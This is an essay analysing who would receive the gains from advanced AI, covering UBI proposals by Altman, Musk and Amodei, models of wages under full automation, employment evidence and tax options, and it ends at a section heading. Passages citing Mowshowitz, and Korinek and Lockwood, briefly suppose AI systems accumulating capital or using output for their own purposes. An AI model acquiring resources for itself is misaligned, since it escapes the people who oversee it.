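# Who would receive the gains from advanced AI: universal basic income, life extension, freedom and the role of the state

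## What has been promised, and the steps the promise depends on

If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work that people now do for pay, who will receive what it produces? Leaders of AI companies have mostly given optimistic public answers. They expect an income for everyone without work, medicine that lengthens healthy life, and more freedom for people to live as they choose. Economists who take the technology just as seriously tend to agree that the new wealth could pay for a great deal, but doubt that it would spread by itself. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that without redistribution a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, would capture most of the gains.

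Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do for pay. Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task, including physical ones, without human help. The economist Anton Korinek treats the two as separate events, and in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) he assumes that capable robots follow soon after AGI.

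Capital means produced goods that are used to produce other goods, such as factories, data centres and robots, and the financial claims on them, such as shares. National income divides into a labour share, which workers receive as pay, and a capital share, which goes to owners. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no work requirement and no means test. Some definitions also specify how large the payment should be. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, quoted in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, asks for enough to live free of economic insecurity, which would cost much more than a token payment. Life extension is medicine that slows or reverses ageing to lengthen healthy life beyond its present limits. Good health care for all would be a smaller achievement, since it would bring more people up to limits that some already reach.

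### Three statements about income

Sam Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, made the oldest and most detailed of the three promises in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became about twice as powerful for the same price every two years, and Altman asked readers to imagine the cost of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years. He argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of supply, so when robots do the labour, the cost of building a house falls towards the cost of renting the robots, which are cheap to rent if other robots built them.

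Besides lower prices, Altman's plan promised every citizen over 18 a yearly distribution of dollars and shares from a proposed American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, assumed that both would double within ten years, and subtracted 15% because the tax itself would reduce their value. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or roughly Altman's figure of $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

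The $13,500 figure depends very little on AI. Company values have, by Altman's account, at least doubled per decade on average over the past century, and only his assumption about land goes beyond the historical rate. Altman gives AI as a reason to expect faster growth than this, and as the reason $13,500 would buy far more than it does now. But in his example of the house, robots build it "on land you already own". Someone without land would still have to buy or rent some, at a price that Altman expected to rise.

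The essay was also more conditional than its reputation suggests. Altman wrote that AI would produce enough for everyone "if we as a society manage it responsibly", and that without a change of policy most people would end up worse off than they were in 2021. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman now thinks cash payments alone are not enough and favours ownership stakes.

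Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes a larger promise with less explanation. In a 2025 post quoted by Quartz, he said "universal high income" would bring everyone "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else". Early in 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that he had said little else about what such an income would look like. In a post on 17 April 2026, Musk wrote that the best answer to unemployment from AI was "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that the cheques would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services by far more than the money supply grew.

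The point about inflation is partly right. If output grows faster than the money people spend on it, prices on average need not rise. But the things people most want can still become more expensive while the average stays flat. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* includes a reply from Pratyush Rai, head of the company Merlin AI, who objected that people with high-income cheques would all be competing for the same houses, land and schools. Korinek makes the objection more generally. Relative prices are what matter in an economy, so if computers and robots become cheap relative to land, land becomes expensive relative to them. An income that buys a lot of manufactured goods could then buy rather little housing.

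Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been the most guarded of the three. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that if AI displaces workers on a large scale and permanently lowers the demand for labour, it will probably be necessary to provide "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He mentions two possible mechanisms, universal capital accounts and a UBI financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (the profit from selling assets). He considers lasting job loss dangerous and would rather avoid it. His first recommendations are better statistics, insurance for workers who must take lower-paid jobs, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff.

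Amodei also warns that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and he expects fast growth to create the tax base for sharing the gains. A legislature would still have to decide to use that tax base. He says Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes beyond recognition in that time.

Altman makes a conditional proposal, Musk makes a prediction, and Amodei describes what would become necessary. In all three, the state collects or issues the money, so how reliable the promise is depends on the state's reasons for keeping it.

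### What AI can do in December 2026

Full automation has not arrived. Amodei reports that AI models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In mid-2026 the best system completed 16.1% of them at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5% eight months earlier, according to The Decoder. Even a very high score would fall short of full automation because, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike whole professions.

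### From a surplus to a person

Suppose the technology does get there. For the promise to come true for one particular person, all of the following must go right:

1. AI produces a large surplus, that is, output far beyond what it costs to run the machines and to keep people at their present standard of living.
2. People keep wages they can live on, or else lose them and get an income from somewhere else.
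3. Some party controls the surplus.
4. That party is able to share it.
5. It has a reason to share it.
6. The sharing lasts.
7. The share reaches the person in question.

The surplus is the best-supported part of the optimists' case. In one model that Korinek describes, an economy that automates all its work within 20 years goes on to grow at 18% a year, fast enough to double in a little over four years. In the scenario where some tasks always remain for people, growth stays at about 2%. These results depend on assumptions about how complex human work is and how quickly AI masters it, so they illustrate what full automation might do but don't predict when it would happen. Wages matter because people who still earn well can buy their share of the new output without relying on anyone's generosity.

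Control of the surplus follows ownership, at least at first, and ownership is very uneven. Growiec and colleagues observe that each person has only one brain to hire out but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The Gini coefficient measures such inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They add that a country's residents are no better off if foreigners own the machines than if an autonomous AI system keeps the proceeds for itself, because the residents do not receive the income in either case.

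Korinek argues that if output rises quickly while wages fall, those in control could compensate workers with only "a small sliver" of the increase, and everybody can end up better off, owners included. Korinek adds that this solution may meet serious political obstacles. There are also practical obstacles. Altman foresaw that companies might move offshore or stay private to escape the tax, and suggested rules against both.

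The optimistic statements offer the least argument for why anyone would share the gains. Altman did give a reason, which is that the fund would be enormously popular and would make the politicians who embraced it popular too. President Donald Trump reasoned similarly in June 2026, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that if the public gets something back from AI, it "will become very rich" and the arrangement will be very popular. Popularity is a real motive where politicians need votes and a weaker one where they don't, and it gives the owners of the machines no reason of their own to share.

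Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax to a fixed range because he worried that people would keep voting themselves more money. The lower end of the range would also protect the payment from cuts, as long as governments obeyed the constitution. His fund would pay only adult American citizens. A foreign worker in Texas or a farmer in Kenya would receive nothing from it, even though they could lose as much to automation as any citizen.

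### Why "could" does not give "would"

Hunger persists in the United States, although the country plainly has the means to end it. Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Household Food Security in the United States in 2024*, found that 13.7% of households had trouble at some time in the year providing enough food for all their members because they lacked money or other resources. In 5.4% of households, some members ate less as a result. Feeding America's *Food insecurity reaches every U.S. community* (2026) estimates the shortfall at $33.7 billion for 47.9 million people. A yearly levy of 0.07% on American companies, which Altman valued at $50 trillion in 2021, would have raised that amount. That is about one thirty-seventh of the rate he proposed for his fund.

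The division makes the task look easier than it is, because a government would have to find the right households and pay each of them the right amount. The country already runs large food programmes, but Feeding America reports that about 25 million of the people who lacked secure access to food had incomes too high to qualify for federal food aid. That aid is also insecure. FRAC (2026), a group that campaigns against hunger, described the cuts then taking effect in the main food programme as the largest in the programme's history.

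Even if AI makes the surplus so large that sharing it costs the owners next to nothing, they may not share it. By the measure above, feeding these households already costs next to nothing, and lowering the relative cost further would not by itself supply whatever has been missing. This does not make sharing unlikely in an automated economy, but anyone who predicts it needs a reason other than the size of the surplus.

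### Money, medicine and freedom

How hard the steps are depends on the good being promised. Cash is the easiest because it is divisible, so a government can start with a small payment and raise it. Altman proposed doing this, with the full tax rate taking effect only once the economy had grown by half. Divisibility also makes cash easy to cut a little at a time.

Life-extending treatments must be invented before anyone can distribute them, and predictions about this vary. Once a treatment exists, copying the knowledge costs almost nothing, but the law may still restrict it. Korinek notes that patents can put life-saving treatments out of people's reach even where production is very cheap. Patients also need someone to pay for their care. When Musk told reporters at the White House in September 2026 that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than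 he gets himself, a reporter replied, "Not if they haven't got a job". Musk answered that jobs have always changed. Discussing this exchange in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that 26.7 million Americans went the whole previous year without health insurance, although the US spends almost twice as much per person on health as comparable rich countries do.

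Freedom depends only partly on money. Altman treated it as something that comes with money, and wrote of the "freedoms, powers, autonomies, and opportunities that come with economic self-determination". A person with an independent income can indeed leave a bad employer, but freedom also depends on what other people are unable to do to you, and an income cannot secure that. A government could send every citizen a generous income and still use AI against them. Amodei describes how AI might infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from data that is already widely available, and how an automated army might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse.

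## Whether people could still live on wages

If people could still earn a good living after full automation, they would not need owners or governments to share the surplus. There is some reason to hope they could, because pay in the industrial countries rose over two centuries while machines took over one task after another. Whether pay would keep rising depends on what caused the rise.

### Hammers and hands

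The usual explanation is that machines needed people to run them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates this with hammers. When there are too many hammers for the hands available, hammers lose value and hands gain it. As owners accumulated capital, each additional machine earned them less than the one before, and the workers who could operate it could ask for higher wages. Economists call capital and labour complements in this situation, and substitutes if one can take the other's place.

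Complementarity also limited the share of income that went to owners of capital. If a few people owned all the oases in a desert and sold the water, each would gain by digging another oasis. But if they all kept digging, the price of water would fall so far that together they would earn less than before, while everyone else would get cheap water. Trammell and Patel think capital has mostly worked this way. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour, and they note that the capital share in developed countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, on the contrary, accumulation by the rich has always tended to raise their share.

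All this holds only while workers are scarce. A robot that can swing a hammer is capital too, and so is a computer that decides where to build. Once capital can do the work that people do, owners can keep adding machines without running short of people to operate them, so they no longer have to outbid each other for workers.

### Three cases

In a model by Growiec and colleagues, output comes from physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and from cognitive work, meaning the decisions and instructions that direct the machines. Machines and cognitive work are complements in all three of the model's cases. People and AI software both supply cognitive work, and the cases differ only in whether the software can do it without people.

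If AI remains a tool, it needs a person to work with it. AI's share of income rises at first but later shrinks towards zero, because software becomes plentiful while human work remains scarce. The labour share settles at a stable level, and capital receives the rest.

If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, people move to the tasks that still need them. Human work stays scarce, and the labour share ends up the same as when AI is a tool, although output grows much more on the way and the period of high AI income may last longer. This happens because when some things become very cheap to produce, spending shifts towards those that remain expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Workers whose tasks are essential and difficult to automate would probably earn much more, but those whose whole job AI can do would earn only what it costs to have a machine do it.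 Manual workers might do better than office workers for a time if robots arrive later than software.

If AI can do every essential task, human work stops being scarce. Software can run on any suitable hardware as soon as that hardware is built, so production is limited by the amount of hardware. Physical capital's share of income tends towards 100% and labour's share towards zero. The share earned by AI software may soar for a time, but it also falls to zero in the end.

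### The level of wages and the share of wages

A labour share of nearly zero sounds like a wage of nearly zero, but the two can move separately. A small version of the model, with made-up numbers, makes this visible. Let output be

Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/S), with S = 0.5H + 0.5A,

where K is capital, S is cognitive work, H is human work and A is work by AI. In the formula for S, a unit of AI work can replace a unit of human work exactly, which is the case of full automation. Suppose also that employers compete, so that a worker earns what one more unit of human work would add to output. With some calculus, the wage comes out as (K/(K + S))². It depends only on how much capital there is for each unit of cognitive work.

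Replacing the formula for S with S = 1/(0.5/H + 0.5/A) represents AI as a tool, because neither people nor AI can then do much without the other. Human work stays at 1 in every row of the table.

| Situation | Capital (K) | AI work (A) | Output (Y) | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 25% |
| AI needs people, K doubles | 2 | 19 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
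| AI can replace people, K doubles | 2 | 19 | 3.33 | 0.028 | 0.8% |
| AI can replace people, K grows tenfold | 10 | 19 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 2.5% |

The two middle rows have the same machines and the same amount of AI. The wage almost quadruples when AI needs people, but falls by almost nine tenths when AI can replace them, even though output grows more. The wage falls because 19 units of AI work now compete with one unit of human work to direct only two units of capital.

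The last row has as many machines per unit of cognitive work as at the start, and the wage is back at 0.25, so a worker can buy as much output as before. But the economy now produces ten times as much, so the labour share has dropped from 25% to 2.5%, and all the growth has gone to the owners of machines and software. With more capital, the wage would rise above its old level, up to a limit of 1.

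Wages under full automation therefore depend on how fast software grows relative to hardware. Growiec and colleagues make assumptions that imply different outcomes. In their limit, all income goes to capital, which requires AI work to outgrow the machines indefinitely. In the example, this drives the wage to zero. But they also assume that capital and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run, which would hold the wage steady. Copying software is much faster than building power stations and robot factories, so a period of low wages seems likelier early on than later, though it could still last for a large part of somebody's life.

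The example leaves out at least two things that could push wages lower. Workers need equipment made for them, such as offices and vehicles with seats, and investors may stop paying for it if machines that run without people are more profitable. The example also leaves out land. If land becomes expensive, as Korinek expects, a worker whose wage buys the same quantity of goods on average could still be unable to pay the rent.

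Pay has risen before while labour's share of income fell. Kausik (2026) estimates that the fall in the American labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries he examined. These estimates come from economies that still needed human workers, so they support the distinction between the level of wages and labour's share of income but do not show what happens when people are no longer needed.

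### Would inequality then grow without limit?

Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would rise unless governments step in. They start from who owns capital today. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Many people with modest savings have them in a house, and an ordinary house near Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would become extreme but stop rising. Trammell and Patel suggest the income Gini coefficient would level off at 0.95. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

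Trammell and Patel expect wealth to keep concentrating, for two reasons. Rich people save a larger part of their income. They also earn higher returns, because large investors can hire better managers and buy into young companies before these sell shares to the public. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. In the past, accumulation by the rich lowered returns and raised wages, which let others catch up. New entrepreneurs also displaced old fortunes, and heirs wasted them. After full automation, wages would be negligible compared with capital income, and machines would do the work of entrepreneurs, so a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those among the richest at the time of the transition who saved most and invested for the long run. Trammell and Patel see a worldwide progressive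 tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

The claim is about relative positions. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that absolute wages "may even be very high" under full automation. Their argument also needs more than automation, because the endless widening comes entirely from differences in saving and returns. Growiec and colleagues assume that the concentration of capital stays as it is, and in their model income inequality rises only until it matches the inequality of capital ownership. The differences in saving and returns are well documented today, but AI could shrink the gap in returns by giving small savers access to investments now open only to large ones, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

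#### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but sees a large gap between that and 100%. He describes two ways that gap could close: machines become perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital keeps growing forever relative to labour.

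Albrecht overstates the effect of perfect substitution when he says it would make labour worthless however much capital there was. In the example above, AI is a perfect substitute for people, and the wage is still 0.25 when there are enough machines. A perfect substitute brings a worker's pay down to the price of the same work done by AI, and that price can be high if the work is valuable and a shortage of hardware limits how much AI can run. The share of income paid as wages, rather than the wage itself, must become tiny when AI work multiplies.

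His argument about endless accumulation is stronger. People save only if they expect a return that makes up for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. A machine must also earn enough to cover its own loss of value, and AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. If it loses 30% a year and savers require 3% for waiting, each new machine must produce at least 33% of its price every year. Capital could grow without limit only if this stayed true no matter how many machines already existed. If new machines ever produced less than that, accumulation would stop, and labour would keep some part of income.

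But machines go out of date because investors can buy something better for the same money, so the progress that raises the hurdle also raises what a new machine can produce. Albrecht acknowledges this and does not claim to know which effect would be larger, but his argument means the end point is no longer certain. This matters a good deal for workers, because if the labour share fell from 60% to 20% while output grew tenfold, total wages would still more than triple.

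Albrecht also observes that most estimates find that capital and labour are poor substitutes today. Trammell and Patel agree, but these estimates cannot resolve their disagreement with Albrecht, because they are based on machines that needed human workers.

#### Would people still pay for other people?

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, expects human work to keep its value because it is human. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. Machines took over the farm work, food became cheap, and people found better-paid occupations that nobody had imagined. He predicts that buyers will value art more when they know a person made it, and that people will prefer human partners and company to robots. He expects an economy of courtship and status to grow around that preference.

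The comparison with farming is weak support for this. Displaced farm workers moved to factories and offices because those still needed workers, but full automation by definition leaves no such place. The preference for human work is a better argument, since a machine cannot satisfy it by becoming more capable. Trammell and Patel partly allow for this preference. Their conclusion doesn't require machines to take every job, as long as most buyers consider the machine-made version a reasonable replacement and don't shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful.

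Thompson puts labour's traditional share of the economy at about 66%. In an economy ten times as large, workers as a group would earn what they do now if buyers preferred human work enough to spend only 6.6% of their income on it, which does not seem impossible.

Demand for human work would support more people in some jobs than in others. One podcaster can entertain millions of listeners, so even a large audience for human podcasts supports few podcasters. Care and teaching would employ more people, because each carer or teacher can look after only a small number of people. Demand would also depend on the tastes of people with money, who would mostly be owners of capital.

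Governments could add to the demand for workers. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, proposes spending the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*. Those workers would earn wages, but taxes would fund them, so their pay would need the same political support as a universal income.

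#### Would today's property rights last?

In his January 2026 reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, some of which he says they never state. The conclusion requires humans to stay in control and remain the main owners of capital, and governments to respect private property indefinitely, even when one family owns whole galaxies. Mowshowitz finds this very unlikely. If AI systems can own property, he argues, the systems told to seek the best returns will get them and end up with the capital. If voters keep their power, he expects them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes long before inequality reaches its limit. Thompson also thinks it odd that such capable machines would still operate under the property law of 2025.

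This is a serious objection to the forecast that today's richest families will inherit the future. It is no reassurance to people who live on wages, because labour doesn't become scarcer when the rich lose their fortunes to an AI system or a new regime. It also weakens the advice to buy shares now as protection against losing a job later, since shares are only worth having if the law continues to protect shareholders' ownership.

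Mowshowitz objects to leaving everything to the market because, however far prices fall, people with neither capital nor useful labour will starve unless somebody gives them something. The same objection applies to Thompson, who asks why it should matter who owns the robots if everyone's material wishes come true.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

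Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so AI has not caused a general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has not adjusted.

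Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. AI may still be a cause, because the declines occur mostly where people use it to automate tasks, not where they use it to assist with them. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for remote work and interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Their sample also has too many large firms to represent the whole economy.

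Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and at RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former Commerce Secretary, helped to found, used a simpler method. They projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present and compared the result with actual employment. According to Irwin and Brown, they reported in November 2026 that there were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend would give. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people whom companies never hired, and name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

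Such a figure depends heavily on the trend line and on which jobs count as white-collar. Earlier in 2026 the institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, used a different definition in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and arrived at twice as many. A comparison in Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) is more telling for the future of wages. Whatever the reason, output in the core white-collar sectors kept growing for three years while employment there fell to 1.9% below its November 2022 peak.

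The pattern is similar among young people in France. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. When fewer people leave their jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so part of the drop in hiring may have little to do with AI.

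The Canadian figures support this account less well. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada found employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations at every level of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for the young, as in the other two countries. It was also weaker for people without a degree, which would be surprising if AI were mainly taking over graduates' work.

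Together, the studies make it plausible that AI is already reducing demand for beginners in some office jobs, but they give no sign of a general collapse in employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that even today's total effect is impossible to determine, because the period is short and firms still make only modest use of AI.

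This evidence cannot be used to predict what full automation would do to wages, because every economy in the data still needs people for essential tasks. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, workers as a group do well for as long as that remains true, even if AI does nearly everything else. Wages could therefore be steady in 2026 and still collapse later. The drop in entry-level hiring does not show that a collapse is coming either, since people in the model also lose some tasks and move to others when automation is only partial. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the young people whom employers are not hiring find other work at similar pay, and whether wages keep rising where AI can do most of the job. But even if both were happening, it would be in an economy that still needed people, so a government that waited for wages to fall before preparing another source of income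 might get very little warning.

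## What a universal income would cost and who could be taxed

If automation drives wages down, how heavy a tax would make up the loss? A hypothetical economy of ten people produces 1,000 a year. Each person earns a wage of 60, and one of them also owns all the capital and receives the other 400. Automation then triples output to 3,000 and cuts each wage to 15. Wages now total 150, and the owner receives 2,850 from capital.

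Paying 45 to each of the ten would bring the other nine back to 60. It would cost 450, about 16% of the income from capital. The owner would still have 2,460, more than five times the 460 they had before. A 30% tax on income from capital would fund a payment of 85.5 to each person. The nine would then have 100.5 each, two thirds more than they ever earned by working, and the owner would keep about 2,096.

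The 16% depends on three assumptions: that the state can tax all the income from capital, that the owner needs none of it to keep the machines running, and that 60 still buys what it used to. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when these assumptions are dropped one at a time, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Income the state can tax | Revenue needed | Tax rate |
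|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,850 | 450 | 16% |
| The owner hides half the income or moves it abroad | 1,425 | 450 | 32% |
| Half of what remains goes on replacing worn-out machines | 712.5 | 450 | 63% |
| Rent rises from 20 to 60 per person | 712.5 | 850 | 119% |

In the last row, the nine need 100 each to live as they did before, and no tax could raise the money. If the cost of everything except rent fell from 40 to 10, as Altman and Musk more or less expect, the required tax rate would fall to 77%. The surplus in this economy is easily large enough to support everyone, but the state could still fail to support them if too much of it escapes tax or if land becomes too expensive.

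The state also has schools, courts and hospitals to pay for, and today it pays for them largely by taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out the most that a tax on wages can raise. As a share of output it is

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people change their hours of work when their take-home pay changes. With ε at 0.5, the maximum in the ten-person economy is 46% of output before automation and just under 5% afterwards, and to get that 5% the state would have to take 98% of everybody's wages. American taxes come to about a quarter of national output. If the ten-person state used to spend 250 on public services and wants to go on doing so, it needs 700 instead of 450, or 25% of the income from capital even when none of it escapes.

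### How capable AI would have to be

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how productive AI would have to become before the American government could pay every adult $12,000 a year without raising its corporate tax rate. The payments would cost about 11% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

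In the model, machines can do a fixed 42% of all tasks. AI makes them better at those tasks, which raises the share of national income that goes to capital. Running the AI uses up 60% of this capital income, and the government collects 14.5% of the rest, roughly what large American companies actually pay in federal tax on their profits. Nayebi calculates that to fund a universal income, AI would have to make automation about 5.6 times as productive as it is without AI. The figure is 4.8 times if running costs are lower and 7.6 times if they are higher. If the government collected a third, 3.2 times would be enough.

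The figure of 5.6 is inconsistent with the model's own assumptions. The government receives 14.5% of the 40% that remains after costs, which is 5.8% of capital income. Even if all income in the country went to capital, that would be only 5.8% of GDP, and the payment costs 11%, so no AI could fund it at these costs and this tax rate, however capable it was. The formula produces an answer only because it doesn't cap capital's share of income at 100%. At 5.6 times, that share is about 190%.

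The result for a one-third share holds up, although capital would have to receive 83% of all income. The government would have to collect at least 27.5% of capital income for the payment to be possible at all. A payment of 5% of GDP, or about $5,450 per adult, would be possible at today's 14.5% once AI reached 3.3 times. Nayebi argues that better tax collection can substitute for a good deal of progress in AI. His numbers support the stronger conclusion that a country with weak collection cannot make up for it by waiting for better AI.

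The 60% is a rough figure based on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs, and running costs could fall a long way. If they fell below 24%, even the present tax rate would be enough in principle. Nayebi also assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work and does not account for companies shifting profits abroad. The 2026 revision, which gave the paper its present title, uses the universal income as a yardstick for any broad payment, not as a recommendation. In it, Nayebi also finds that monopolies make the payment easier to fund because they leave larger profits to tax. He does not recommend monopoly, but a government that breaks up the large AI companies may also reduce its revenue.

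### Which taxes would last

A tax can fund a universal income only if it still raises revenue once machines do the work. Growiec and colleagues compared most of the proposed taxes on this point, using the model in which income under full automation ends up with the owners of physical capital. The table combines their results with the practical difficulties that other economists raise.

| Tax on | What happens to it under full automation | Main difficulty |
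|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Comes to cover nearly all income | Owners can invest abroad or save less |
| Computing hardware and robots | Grows with the economy | Fewer machines get built |
| Use of AI | Shrinks towards nothing as a share of income | Companies can run their own models |
| Land | Lasts, because nobody can move or hide land | Land earns only a small part of income |
| Consumption | Lasts for as long as owners spend | Misses what owners reinvest |
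| Wealth | Grows with capital | Private companies are hard to value |

Taxes on the use of AI attract the most political attention but do worst in this comparison. They usually apply to tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that companies count to bill for the use of a language model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the bill. At a rate of 10%, a company that charges a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count. The government would collect the tax where the customer is, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its offices or patents to a tax haven.

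Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to help at first, perhaps more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own the AI companies. They expect the benefit to shrink later as software's share of income falls. That decline depends on competition. If two or three companies could keep charging far more than their models cost to run, some of the income would still go to software, and the tax would continue to raise money.

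Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, because taxing the AI that companies use in production would discourage them from producing. But when a company replaces an accountant with an AI system, the buyer is a business, so the tax would exempt the use of AI that replaces paid workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that if a government taxed only API use, meaning paid access to another company's model, companies could respond by running models themselves.

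*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a tax on AI companies' revenue works better than a fixed charge per token, such as the one the investor Mark Cuban has proposed, because revenue, unlike the number of tokens, follows the value of the service. This criticism does not apply to Irwin and colleagues' surcharge, which is a percentage of the price.

#### Consumption first, capital later

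Korinek and Lockwood would begin with a tax on consumption. If the rate stays the same every year, people gain nothing by changing when they spend, so the tax does not discourage saving and investing. They show that it amounts to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on prices takes the same amount as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out in equal amounts, would cause no inefficiency in a simple automated economy.

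How much a tax on spending raises depends on how much the rich spend. Suppose the ten-person state uses only this tax and wants the other nine people to be able to buy 60 worth of goods each, after tax. If the owner buys 2,000 worth of goods a year, a 23% tax is enough. If the owner buys only 400 worth and invests the rest in more machines, the tax must be 132%. Trammell and Patel reply that people eventually spend what they invest, but they acknowledge that owners could delay spending until a government lowers the rate.

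Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fail eventually, because a few owners may already have everything they want to buy, or AI systems may use the output for purposes of their own. The state would then have to tax capital directly. They compare setting this tax to harvesting from a growing tree, since whatever people take this year cannot grow for next year. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4% of capital each year, which equals the rate at which people prefer income now to income later. It rises to about 11% when people care more about evening out their consumption over time and capital is very productive.

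For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood would postpone taxes on computing hardware and robots, where Growiec and colleagues want to concentrate taxation. Korinek and Lockwood worry about slowing investment, while Growiec and colleagues worry about who ends up with the income. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss, would have governments cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find the charge harder to avoid because they would pay it before building.

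#### Land and wealth

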